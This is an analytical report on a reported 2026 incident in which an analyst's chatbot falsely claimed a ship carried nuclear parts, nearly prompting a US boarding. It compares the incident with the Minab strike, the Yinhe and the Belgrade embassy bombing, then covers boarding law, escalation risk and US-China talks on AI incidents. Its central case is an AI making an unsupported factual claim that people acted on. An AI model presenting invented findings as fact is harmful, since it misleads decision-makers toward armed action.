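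The errors also had different origins. The record on the school had once been right, and the basic problem, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), was that it stayed the same after the site changed. The claim about the ship apparently never had any support. People also had years to find the error at Minab, where the military kept revalidating the target after 2019, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine. The false report about the ship may have existed for only days or hours before someone examined it.

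### What "AI error" means in each case

The ship episode was an AI error and the Minab strike was not, if an AI error is one that software doing its job perfectly would have avoided. With a chatbot that never made an unsupported claim, the analyst would have read that the evidence did not show a nuclear cargo, or that an item had both civil and nuclear uses. There would have been no false report and no reason to prepare the boarding. But if Maven's job was only to combine the records it received and rank the targets, a flawless version would still have recommended the school, because the record was wrong.

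A good objection to the test is that, for an officer who relied on Maven's list of recommended targets, a list that included a school was wrong, even though the software had processed a bad record correctly. Whether this counts as a fault in Maven depends on what the military required it to do, and Palantir and some of the staff who used it understood that differently. If the contract or the training materials promised that Maven would check for bad records, the label "AI error" would fit much better. Otherwise the error was relying on Maven for checks it was not meant to perform.

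"AI error" also describes the ship episode incompletely. The chatbot made the false claim, but people released the report and planned an armed operation before anyone compared the claim with the original evidence. If a junior colleague had made the same mistake, most people would blame both the colleague and the office that released the report.

The label affects what the military tries to fix. A more reliable model might have prevented the false report about the ship, and correcting the Defense Intelligence Agency's record on the school would have saved the school, but neither fix would have prevented the other error. A person with enough time to examine the original evidence and the authority to stop the operation could have helped in both cases. Better software does not by itself provide such people, and staff cuts before the Minab strike had removed some of them.

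How the errors are described also affects who takes the blame. A headline about the Pentagon blaming AI is fairly convenient for commanders who bypassed alerts and officials who cut the civilian protection staff, while one about human error helps the companies that sell the software. Inspectors general could avoid this by asking a narrower question about each case. For the ship, they would need the analyst's chatbot conversation and the manifest to see which claim was false and whether the analyst's question had suggested it. For the school, they would need to find out whether anyone skipped a check because Maven had already recommended the site.

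## Two earlier US errors involving China: the Yinhe in 1993 and the Belgrade embassy in 1999

Press accounts of the ship episode claimed that a chatbot made the error possible and that boarding the ship could have led to war. Two American mistakes from the 1990s help to test these claims. In 1993 the United States wrongly insisted for weeks that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Neither mistake involved a language model or led to war.

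### The Yinhe

The Yinhe was a Chinese container ship that sailed a regular route to the Gulf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), US intelligence learned in the summer of 1993 that Iran had placed a large order for chemicals with China, and began tracking and photographing the ship when it left Dalian on July 15. Officials believed it carried thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make mustard and nerve agents.

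John Tkacik, then a China specialist at the State Department, later called this "solid gold intelligence" in an oral history excerpted by van Heijst (2018). The president's daily intelligence briefing included the claim. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, had lost patience with Chinese arms exports, and word spread in the government that he planned to stop the ship on the high seas.

The CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if Washington revealed what it knew. US diplomats therefore first asked the Chinese foreign ministry, in general terms, whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad. The ministry replied the next day that it did not. The US ambassador raised the Yinhe only after that reply, and after Washington had made sure that the ship had left Chinese waters.

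Customs officers in Singapore checked the manifest and found the suspect container, bound for Iran. The captain agreed to let them look inside, but the containers stood so close together in the hold that nobody could open the doors. The officers shone their flashlights down and gave up without learning what the container held. At the next stop, Jakarta, US military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port. Tkacik dated that stop to late August, which must be a slip of memory, since the ship was near the Gulf by August 8.

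US officials sounded more certain as the dispute became public. One told reporters on August 9 that the ship held "tens of tons" of chemicals for Iran's weapons plants. The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher claimed to have "reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board," although US intelligence had alleged only that the ship carried ingredients for them.

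China made the dispute public on August 8, complaining that American warships and aircraft were harassing the ship. It later said that the Yinhe had drifted at sea for more than 20 days while its crew ran short of fresh water. According to Chinese accounts, the United States also cut off the ship's satellite navigation, but Washington has not confirmed this. The Clinton administration denied that the Navy had interfered with the ship's progress. A senior US official conceded that boarding the ship without permission would be illegal, so Washington needed China to agree to a search.

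The two governments agreed to search the ship at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led the search, with Chinese representatives and American experts present, and began to open every container. The container US intelligence had singled out held "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff," Tkacik recalled. A Chinese spokesman declared the ship clear before the search was over, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). On September 4 all three governments certified that neither chemical was aboard.

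The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate." American officials said there would be "no apology" because they had acted in good faith on several sources, all of which had proved wrong, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008). In the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, one senior official argued that showing the United States would act on such reports mattered more than whether the chemicals were aboard. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that the embarrassment would make everyone "super-cautious."

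### Why the intelligence was wrong

Nobody has publicly settled what went wrong, but there are three main theories. Some US officials maintained that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had secretly unloaded or dumped them. This is hard to reconcile with the surveillance, or with containers stacked so tightly that customs officers could not open one, although the cargo could have been switched before the ship reached Singapore.

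Other officials suspected a "sting," in which China fed the United States false information to embarrass it. They noted that China had publicized the dispute first and had proposed a third-party inspection as early as August 4. But an innocent government would also have had reason to do both. Tkacik thought a set-up was possible but never found out whether there had been one.

The third and most ordinary theory is that the chemicals were meant to be shipped but were never on board. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, said in 1994 that they had been on an early version of the manifest but that Chinese customs had stopped them from leaving. Tkacik also allowed that a container might have missed the ship. In either case, the intelligence could have been accurate when US agencies collected it and wrong by the time the ship sailed. This would explain why several sources agreed, since all of them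 may have described the same planned shipment.

### The effect on China's policy

China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. It also used the error to cast doubt on other American accusations. Washington had recently imposed sanctions over alleged Chinese exports of missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials deliberately described the Yinhe claims in the same language they had used about those exports, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. They implied that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too. Tkacik said that from then on, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe whenever the United States raised such intelligence, although he thought China's record on arms exports in those years was poor.

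President Jiang Zemin nevertheless chose a conciliatory policy toward Washington, and hardliners and some officers criticized him for it. The longer-lasting effects were on public opinion and technology. Chinese engineers had proposed a national satellite navigation system in the 1980s, but Chinese media have presented the Yinhe's loss of satellite navigation as the reason China built its own system, BeiDou. This account overstates the incident's role, but it helps to explain why the ship is much better known in China than in the United States.

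### The embassy in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. On the night of May 7, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured 27 other people.

George Tenet, the CIA director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. The CIA had wanted to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms-trading agency. It had the right street address but needed coordinates for the bombs. An officer estimated the position from three maps, using building numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of method to find their way on the ground, but it is far too rough for aiming a bomb. The officer's estimate led to the Chinese embassy, about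 300 meters from the real headquarters.

Other staff then checked the coordinates against databases of places that US forces must not hit. The embassy had moved to the new site in 1996, but the databases still listed its old building across town, so the check did not flag the site. The building had no flag or marking that an analyst could recognize in satellite images. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody showed them the target. Each reviewer was in effect judging whether an arms agency was a lawful target. An outdated record contributed to a similar error at Minab 27 years later.

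One intelligence officer believed that the arms agency was in a different building nearby, though he had no idea that the target was an embassy. According to Tenet, he raised his doubts with the military task force in Naples days before the attack, but nobody took the building off the list. When he learned on May 7 that the strike was due that night, he tried again, but the bomber was already on its way. In the ship episode, somebody's doubts did reach a person who could stop the operation.

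Students and other protesters besieged US missions across China for several days, and in Chengdu a crowd set fire to the American consul general's residence. The Chinese government helped organize some of the demonstrations and then restrained them. It also suspended military contacts with the United States and talks on arms control and human rights. President Clinton apologized publicly on May 10. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy, while China paid $2.87 million for damage to US diplomatic buildings.

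The apology and the money did not persuade Beijing that the bombing was an accident. When a senior US diplomat, Thomas Pickering, presented the American findings there in June, the Chinese government called them "anything but convincing." Its disbelief is understandable, because the only target the CIA proposed in the whole war turned out to be the Chinese embassy. In October the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that NATO had bombed the building on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied the report, and no document has come out to support it. Tenet's account is more plausible because it requires only a bad method and several databases with the same gap. The CIA dismissed one officer in 2000 and disciplined six others.

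If US forces had boarded the ship in 2026, American diplomats might have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot had misread the cargo. Millions of Chinese people use chatbots and know that they make things up, so the explanation could have sounded more natural than a map error did in 1999. But officials who already suspected a pretext could equally have seen it as a convenient excuse.

### Errors with and without AI

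The 1990s cases show that similar errors happened without AI. In 1993, human sources and analysts made a very similar false claim about the cargo of the Yinhe, a Chinese ship bound for Iran, and senior officials believed it. In 1999, one officer's wrong estimate of a building's location, along with errors in a few databases, led the US to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The claim holds in a more modest form. A tool that lets one person quickly produce a finding and a polished report can increase the number of false reports, even if each report is no more likely to be false, and can leave less time for doubts. The intelligence on the Yinhe came from several sources, and analysts compared them and asked whether China might be deceiving them before diplomats confronted Beijing. In the ship episode, by CNN's account, one analyst with a chatbot produced both the finding and the polished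 report. Officials had about six weeks between the Yinhe's departure and the search. They used much of that time to repeat the accusation, but there was also time for an inspection that China agreed to.

The extra human work in 1993 still did not produce the right answer. Opening the container helped more than having more sources and analysts. An analyst in 2026 who had checked the manifest by hand could have found the chatbot's mistake, but might also have made the same kind of mistake as Tkacik's colleagues.

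### The boarding in November 2025

Such an operation can go without incident. In November 2025, US forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, took its Iran-bound cargo and let the ship continue, as Faucon and Seligman reported that December.

The cargo reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make guided missiles more accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025). The magazine guessed that the ship was the Honestar, a Panama-flagged bulk carrier that the US Treasury had just sanctioned under an earlier name for carrying a machine used to make gyroscopes. No official has confirmed this. Such operations can have real benefits when the intelligence is right. The magazine suggested that seizing the parts at sea may have reduced the danger of war, because another country might otherwise have attacked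 them after they reached Iran.

China did not respond with force, and the boarding stayed secret for about a month. Secrecy probably helped, since neither government had to react in front of an angry public. The boarding is only a partial precedent for 2026, because the cargo was Chinese but the ship may not have been, and the United States was not yet at war with Iran.

### When a warship may board a foreign ship

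On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board it without that country's consent only in a few cases, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or a lack of nationality. The United States never joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law. Carrying ingredients for chemical weapons is not one of these cases, so Washington had no right to board the Yinhe on its own. Carrying parts for a nuclear weapon is not one either.

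Consent to board can be easier to get when a ship flies the flag of a country other than its owner's, as many do. The United States has agreements with about a dozen countries, including Panama and Liberia, that set up a quick procedure for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or their parts. Under some of these agreements, no reply within a few hours counts as consent. If the ship in 2026 had a Chinese owner and a Panamanian flag, the chatbot's false claim about nuclear parts could have allowed the United States to use this procedure.

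UN sanctions on Iran are a weaker basis for boarding a ship. The Maritime Executive thought that Security Council Resolution 1929 covered the 2025 boarding, since the UN had restored its sanctions that September. But the resolution provides for inspections on the high seas with the consent of the flag country, and China rejected the restoration as invalid.

Had the ship flown China's flag, the United States would have had to rely on the law of war. A country at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying contraband to its enemy. The San Remo Manual, an influential but nonbinding summary of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts published in 1994, sets out several rules that bear on the danger:

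- A neutral merchant ship that clearly resists a search after a warning may become a lawful target.
- Warships of the neutral country can protect its merchant ships from a search by escorting them and vouching for their cargo.
- A ship can agree to divert to a port for inspection, as the Yinhe eventually did.

A boarding based on "reasonable grounds" for suspicion could be lawful even if the suspicion was an honest mistake, but a commander who had not asked where the claim came from would be in a weaker position. China would probably have rejected the American legal case anyway. It responded verbally to two US seizures. Reuters (2026) reported that Beijing criticized the "forced interception" of the Iranian-flagged cargo ship that Marines seized on April 19. When US forces seized a Panama-flagged tanker off Venezuela in December 2025, China called such seizures a "serious violation of international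 law," according to JURIST's *China condemns US seizure of Venezuela-linked tankers*.

### From a boarding to a fight

A boarding would not have been a battle with the Chinese military. Several other things would have had to go wrong first.

The ship's flag matters most at the start. Troops who boarded a Chinese-flagged ship would have taken control of a vessel that Beijing regards as under its jurisdiction. If the ship had flown another flag, China could have protested on behalf of the owner and crew, while the legal dispute went to the flag state. It is unclear from CNN's account which flag the ship flew.

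Then a crew member would have had to resist, or appear to. Merchant crews are usually unarmed and have little reason to fight commandos over a customer's cargo. But a boarding party that expected nuclear components might have arrived at night, in force and very nervous. A sailor running toward the engine room could have looked like a threat. An accident during the landing could also have killed someone without any shooting.

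Israel's raid on the Mavi Marmara in May 2010 shows how badly boarding a ship can go. Israeli commandos landed on the ship, which was trying to break the blockade of Gaza, and fought with activists aboard. Nine activists died at the time, eight Turkish citizens and one Turkish American. Turkey withdrew its ambassador and relations stayed poor for years, but the two countries did not fight. A cargo crew would have been less likely than the activists to resist.

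For the two militaries to shoot at each other, China would also have needed forces within reach. Its navy has kept a small escort group near the Gulf of Aden since 2008 and opened a base in Djibouti in 2017. No Chinese warship is publicly known to have been near the vessel, and one would probably have arrived too late for a raid that lasted an hour. The Yinhe drifted for weeks in 1993. If the Americans had held this vessel that long, China would have had time to send a warship, possibly with orders to escort the vessel out.

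The false report could have done further harm even after a first search found nothing, because officials who believe that a ship holds nuclear parts will not easily release it. Some officials still believed the Yinhe intelligence after inspectors had emptied the ship. An American commander in 2026 might have kept looking for hidden compartments, or ordered the vessel to a port, while Chinese protests grew.

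Finally, one government would have had to choose force over its other options. Beijing could have cancelled the planned summit, restricted exports or harassed US aircraft in the Pacific. Washington could have released the ship and paid for the delay. Both governments had a strong reason to contain the dispute while Trump and Xi were preparing to meet.

### How close the two countries came to war

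Past incidents suggest that Beijing responds to American errors with anger and diplomatic penalties, even when people have died. In another case, on April 1, 2001, a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the 24 Americans from the plane for 11 days and released them after a carefully worded US letter of regret. Tang (2009), who was China's foreign minister during the incident, gives the Chinese side in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*.

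| Incident | Chinese deaths | China's main response |
|---|---|---|
| Yinhe, 1993 | None | Demanded an apology and damages |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Three | Suspended talks and military contacts; allowed protests |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | One | Held the US crew for 11 days |
| Boarding in the Indian Ocean, 2025 | None known | No known use of force |

Four peaceful outcomes do not show that the risk of armed conflict was tiny. If each incident had carried a 20% chance of conflict, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). At a 50% chance each, the figure would be about 6%, so the record is evidence against a risk that high. China was also much weaker in the 1990s. It could not have fought the US Navy in the Gulf in 1993, but by 2026 it had the world's largest navy by number of ships and a growing nuclear arsenal.

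Scholars of crises disagree about how much such incidents matter. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that leaders in a confrontation never fully control it, so each step adds some risk of a war that neither side wants. The political scientist Avery Goldstein raised similar concerns about China in *First Things First* (2013), arguing that Washington and Beijing lacked a shared understanding of each other's limits and that each might be tempted to use force early, believing it could control what followed. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found that Chinese experts also worry that military AI could worsen escalation.

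Dan Reiter of Emory University, however, found only three wars between 1816 and the 1990s that began because one country feared an imminent attack. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) suggests that fear and haste rarely start a war by themselves. One of the three was China's entry into the Korean War against US-led forces that were approaching its border. A boarding in the Middle East would have posed no such threat.

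Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, has shown that Beijing permitted street protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001. This suggests that public anger does not simply force China's leaders to escalate. However, they might not have been able to control public anger in 2026 if videos of a bloody boarding had spread online before censors reacted.

The Maritime Executive judged that a boarding would "almost certainly" have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and the Yinhe case supports that. War would have required much more bad luck and many more bad decisions. If a boarding had a 10% chance of killing a Chinese sailor, China had a 10% chance of answering a death with force, and one in five such clashes grew into a war, the risk of war from a boarding would have been 0.2%, or one in 500. The numbers behind this estimate are guesses. A Chinese flag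 and a Chinese escort nearby could have made the risk several times higher, while a Panamanian flag and a quick release would have made it lower.

CNN's cautious wording fits this evidence better than its source's statement that the report "almost started a war." But even a one-in-500 chance of war between two nuclear powers is a serious risk to take over a claim that somebody could have checked against a manifest.

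## What Washington and Beijing did after the report

The Pentagon responded to CNN's article within hours but neither confirmed nor denied that the ship episode had happened. An unnamed defense official said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence and to adopting new technology responsibly, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The official added that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day, and declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational plans." Special Operations Command Pacific gave Europa Press no statement.

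The official may have been thinking of the late check. Somebody verified the report before troops boarded the ship, so the Pentagon could call the episode a success for its procedures. But it would then have to explain why the check came after the report had circulated and, according to two of CNN's sources, after planes had taken off.

President Trump did not say whether the ship article had prompted his ban on CNN that day. The World Socialist Web Site, which is fiercely critical of US policy, reported in *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026) that neither Washington nor Beijing had officially commented on the article by September 21. This is consistent with the Pentagon official's remarks, which avoided the episode itself. It is unclear whether the White House has addressed the episode since.

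### Admiral Bradley's earlier warnings

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, publicly warned about AI twice in 2026, both times before CNN published its article.

In May Bradley told a special forces conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into "the delivery of lethality." He thought AI might come to determine which targets to hit, but said people needed to be confident that it would direct violence only where they intended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). The department was expanding its use of AI at the time, and early that month had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their services in classified settings.

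Bradley's colleagues were more relaxed about using AI for office work. Melissa Johnson, the command's top acquisition official, wanted it to reduce the mental effort staff spend on "mundane tasks," and Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, its senior enlisted leader, thought AI could handle administrative jobs. Johnson also said that AI was there to enhance special operators' judgment, not replace it, according to the National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*.

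The ship episode shows a problem with being strict about AI in weapons but relaxed about AI in paperwork. The analyst used AI for a mundane task, turning findings into a standard report, and that report led to preparations for an armed boarding. A command that was cautious only about AI in weapons would probably have paid little attention to this use.

In August Bradley spoke at a conference in Honolulu, mainly about deception. He worried that adversaries with simple AI tools were making leaders doubt all digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Bradley said his own staff had plagued him with AI "hijinks," and that an outsider probably couldn't have told the fakes from real material. He also said the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents.

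But Bradley was enthusiastic about AI in intelligence work. He said that faster gathering and analysis let special operators carry out missions that would have been impossible a few years earlier. One of his examples was the April rescue of an American F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines, which required many units to share the same current intelligence. An analyst who learns to distrust every AI-assisted finding could slow a rescue like that.

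Neither speech, as reported, mentioned the ship. Bradley may have known about it, since CNN's sources said a special operations command analyst wrote the false report. However, in Honolulu he described the danger of an enemy planting false information. In the ship episode, by CNN's account, the false information came from a tool an American analyst had chosen to use. Protecting databases from intruders would not have prevented this, although tracing a claim to its original source helps against both dangers.

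### Inspectors general and Congress

It is unclear whether Hegseth or Clayton answered the letter from three Democratic senators asking for investigations, or whether any inspector general had opened an investigation by early December. Inspectors general do not always announce their work, especially when it concerns a secret operation.

The senators had asked for the inspectors general to have unrestricted access, which the law does not guarantee. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general. Both must give Congress their reasons for using it. A planned boarding based on secret intercepts would plausibly qualify, so Hegseth could block an inquiry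 that might criticize his own AI strategy. Trump had dismissed the Pentagon's previous inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

The senators could do little to force an inquiry because they belonged to the minority party, and the majority's committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and largely control subpoenas. Democratic chairs would have those powers in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. A closed hearing with the analyst's supervisor and the officials who stopped the boarding could answer most of the open questions within a day, although the public might learn little from it.

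Before the war, in the annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee how it assesses AI models, and to have a framework for the whole department a year later. Good tests could show how often a model misreads shipping documents, and might help analysts choose a better one. But a model that passes can still be wrong about a particular ship, so someone would still have to check its answer. It is unclear whether Congress has added anything to a later bill because of the ship episode.

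There is also no clear public evidence of a new rule on checking or labeling reports that analysts write with AI. Schuler noted that the military had no single standard for this when the story broke. Central Command's tighter procedures after the Minab strike concerned targets, and an intelligence report about a cargo could reach commanders without going through them. The Pentagon may have changed its rules for such reports without announcing it. However, publishing a rule would have been an easy way to support its claim of rigorous verification, and it could have done so without revealing anything about the ship.

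### Why the autonomous weapons directive does not cover the chatbot

The Pentagon's best-known policy on AI and the use of force is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive almost certainly does not cover a chatbot that an analyst uses to interpret a manifest.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve some designs before development and again before the military fields them.

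A chatbot cannot fire at anything, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only takes pictures. The directive regulates target identification as a function of semi-autonomous weapon systems. The chatbot arguably helped to identify a target, but it had no connection to the weapons the boarding party would have carried. Maven is a harder case because it recommends targets for strikes, although it too is a decision-support system and not a weapon.

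Extending the directive to chatbots would not have solved the problem. The directive is mainly about keeping people in charge of weapons, and people exercised judgment throughout the ship episode. An analyst accepted the answer, planners prepared the interception, and other officials called it off. Their judgment was poor at first because they had a false report. The analyst needed a rule about evidence, like the sourcing standards that the intelligence agencies already have.

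### Beijing's silence and the Chinese press

Beijing did not comment when the story broke, or say whether it had known about the American plans, according to Europa Press. A foreign ministry spokesperson took reporters' questions about AI on September 26, according to China Radio International's Hindi service, but it is unclear whether the ship came up. It is also unclear whether China's defense ministry has commented.

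China had behaved differently in earlier disputes. In 1993 Beijing publicized the American pursuit of the Yinhe, and in April 2026 it twice denied that a ship the Marines had seized was carrying a Chinese "gift" for Iran. In those cases, however, US forces had interfered with a ship or an American official had publicly accused China. In the ship episode nobody had boarded the vessel, and the accusation was known only from anonymous sources who said it was false.

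Beijing had other possible reasons to stay quiet. President Xi was due at the White House six days after the article appeared, and a public quarrel could have spoiled the visit. A protest would also have drawn attention to the cargo, which might still have been contraband under the US definition. The Chinese government may not have known which ship it was.

The Chinese press did cover the story. Sina's *AI差点引爆中美冲突？* (2026) ("Did AI nearly set off a China-US conflict?") said in its headline that fully armed American troops had almost rushed aboard a Chinese ship. The article credited its facts to CNN by way of Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily group, so it was not independent evidence for the episode.

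Global Times used the story to argue for cooperation. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Shen Yi, an internet governance specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Shen thought the two countries needed ways to stop technological failures from turning into security crises, and said they could do this without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Many American critics of the episode would agree with both recommendations.

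The Global Times article attributed the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to CNN's sources in general, although they came from one person. Otherwise it summarized CNN fairly. Its tone was mild, even though Global Times often attacks the United States harshly and the story was embarrassing for the US military. The article still served China's interests by presenting China as a responsible country and American carelessness as the reason cooperation was urgent. It appeared on September 20, hours before an American official in New York described a proposal for such cooperation.

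### The talks on AI incidents

The two countries had made one notable joint statement about AI and weapons before, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and did not define control. It covered only the decision itself, not the warnings and intelligence reports that leaders would rely on to make it. Officials from both governments had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, but the talks did not become regular under Biden.

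On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency." China's official news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI."

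*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side had kept its controls on chip exports out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the mechanism was an "initial outcome" and that other countries might follow the precedent. His assessment was premature because only Washington had described the mechanism, and only as a proposal.

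The ship episode did not necessarily lead to the proposal, which came two days after CNN published its article. Governments usually take longer than that to prepare such offers, and Sedensky's account of the talks does not mention the ship. The story may still have made the offer easier to explain to the public.

Xi's visit to the United States went ahead but apparently did not settle the matter. On October 3, nine days after the planned meeting with Trump, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. It is unclear what else the two leaders agreed about AI at that meeting.

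There was some support in Congress for continuing talks with China on AI. On November 5, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for a lasting dialogue, saying that the Chinese Communist Party did not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their water authorities" any more than Americans did (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

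By November 10, Bessent had told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the two governments intended to set up a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said Trump had ordered the dialogue, which would cover superintelligence, how to assess advanced models before companies release them, and how to maintain human oversight.

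Ten days later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than the 2024 statement, because militaries use AI for many things besides nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control," because a person who approves a recommendation after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

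All these reports of progress came from Bessent. It is unclear whether Beijing describes the agreement the same way, or whether the warning channel was operating by early December.

### What an alert system could have done about the ship

An alert system would probably not have changed the ship episode. A government can warn another about an AI error only after discovering it, and officials learned of the chatbot's mistake only when they examined the report shortly before the planned boarding. They could then remove the danger by calling off the operation, without telling Beijing anything.

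The United States could have told Beijing about the near miss, but an honest account would have revealed that US agencies were collecting intelligence on the ship and that armed troops had nearly boarded it. China could have learned something about American surveillance, and it would have had a new grievance just as Trump and Xi were trying to improve relations.

A Cold War agreement suggests a more realistic scope. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other about certain nuclear accidents, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. The agreement focused on events that might frighten the other side into a dangerous response, and did not require either side to disclose every error inside its own military.

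The table applies the same idea to AI. Its middle two rows are hypothetical versions of the ship episode.

| Situation | What an alert could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officials find the error before the boarding, as happened | Inform Beijing of a near miss | It would reveal US intelligence |
| Troops are aboard and still believe the report | Very little, because nobody suspects the chatbot | The error is still hidden |
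| The search finds nothing and officials trace the false claim | Explain the mistake before the dispute grows | Beijing may not believe the explanation |
| An AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other | Say that the attack was unintended and help to stop it | The country it came from may not know yet |

The system seems best suited to the last situation, the one Walkinshaw described. The victim can see the damage but may not know whether a government ordered it, so a fast and credible message could prevent retaliation. The ship episode was different because the boarding never took place, so there was no damage to explain.

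An alert could have helped most if US troops had boarded the ship and found no nuclear parts. Washington could have told Beijing within hours that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and that the ship was free to go. Even then, someone in Beijing would have had to answer. After the Belgrade bombing in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for days to take a call from President Clinton. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. The two countries already had phone lines for such calls, so adding another would not by itself have solved the problem.

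If the new channel connects AI specialists or finance officials, a warning might also take hours to reach the commanders who need it. Bessent and He Lifeng mainly handle economic policy, while naval officers and diplomats would have managed a confrontation over a ship. The two governments could avoid this delay by linking the channel to their existing military lines.

Washington could also have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending anyone. In 1993 the two governments eventually resolved the Yinhe dispute with a joint inspection. But asking would have warned a guilty shipper, and American officials who believed the nuclear claim would have had little reason to trust a Chinese denial.

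The dialogue could be more useful if the two militaries compared how they check AI-assisted intelligence. China's methods matter to the United States too, because a Chinese analyst's chatbot could just as easily misidentify the cargo of an American ship. The two countries could describe their rules to each other without revealing their models or sources. One such rule would have a second person read the original documents before troops board a foreign vessel, and either country could adopt it without waiting for the other.
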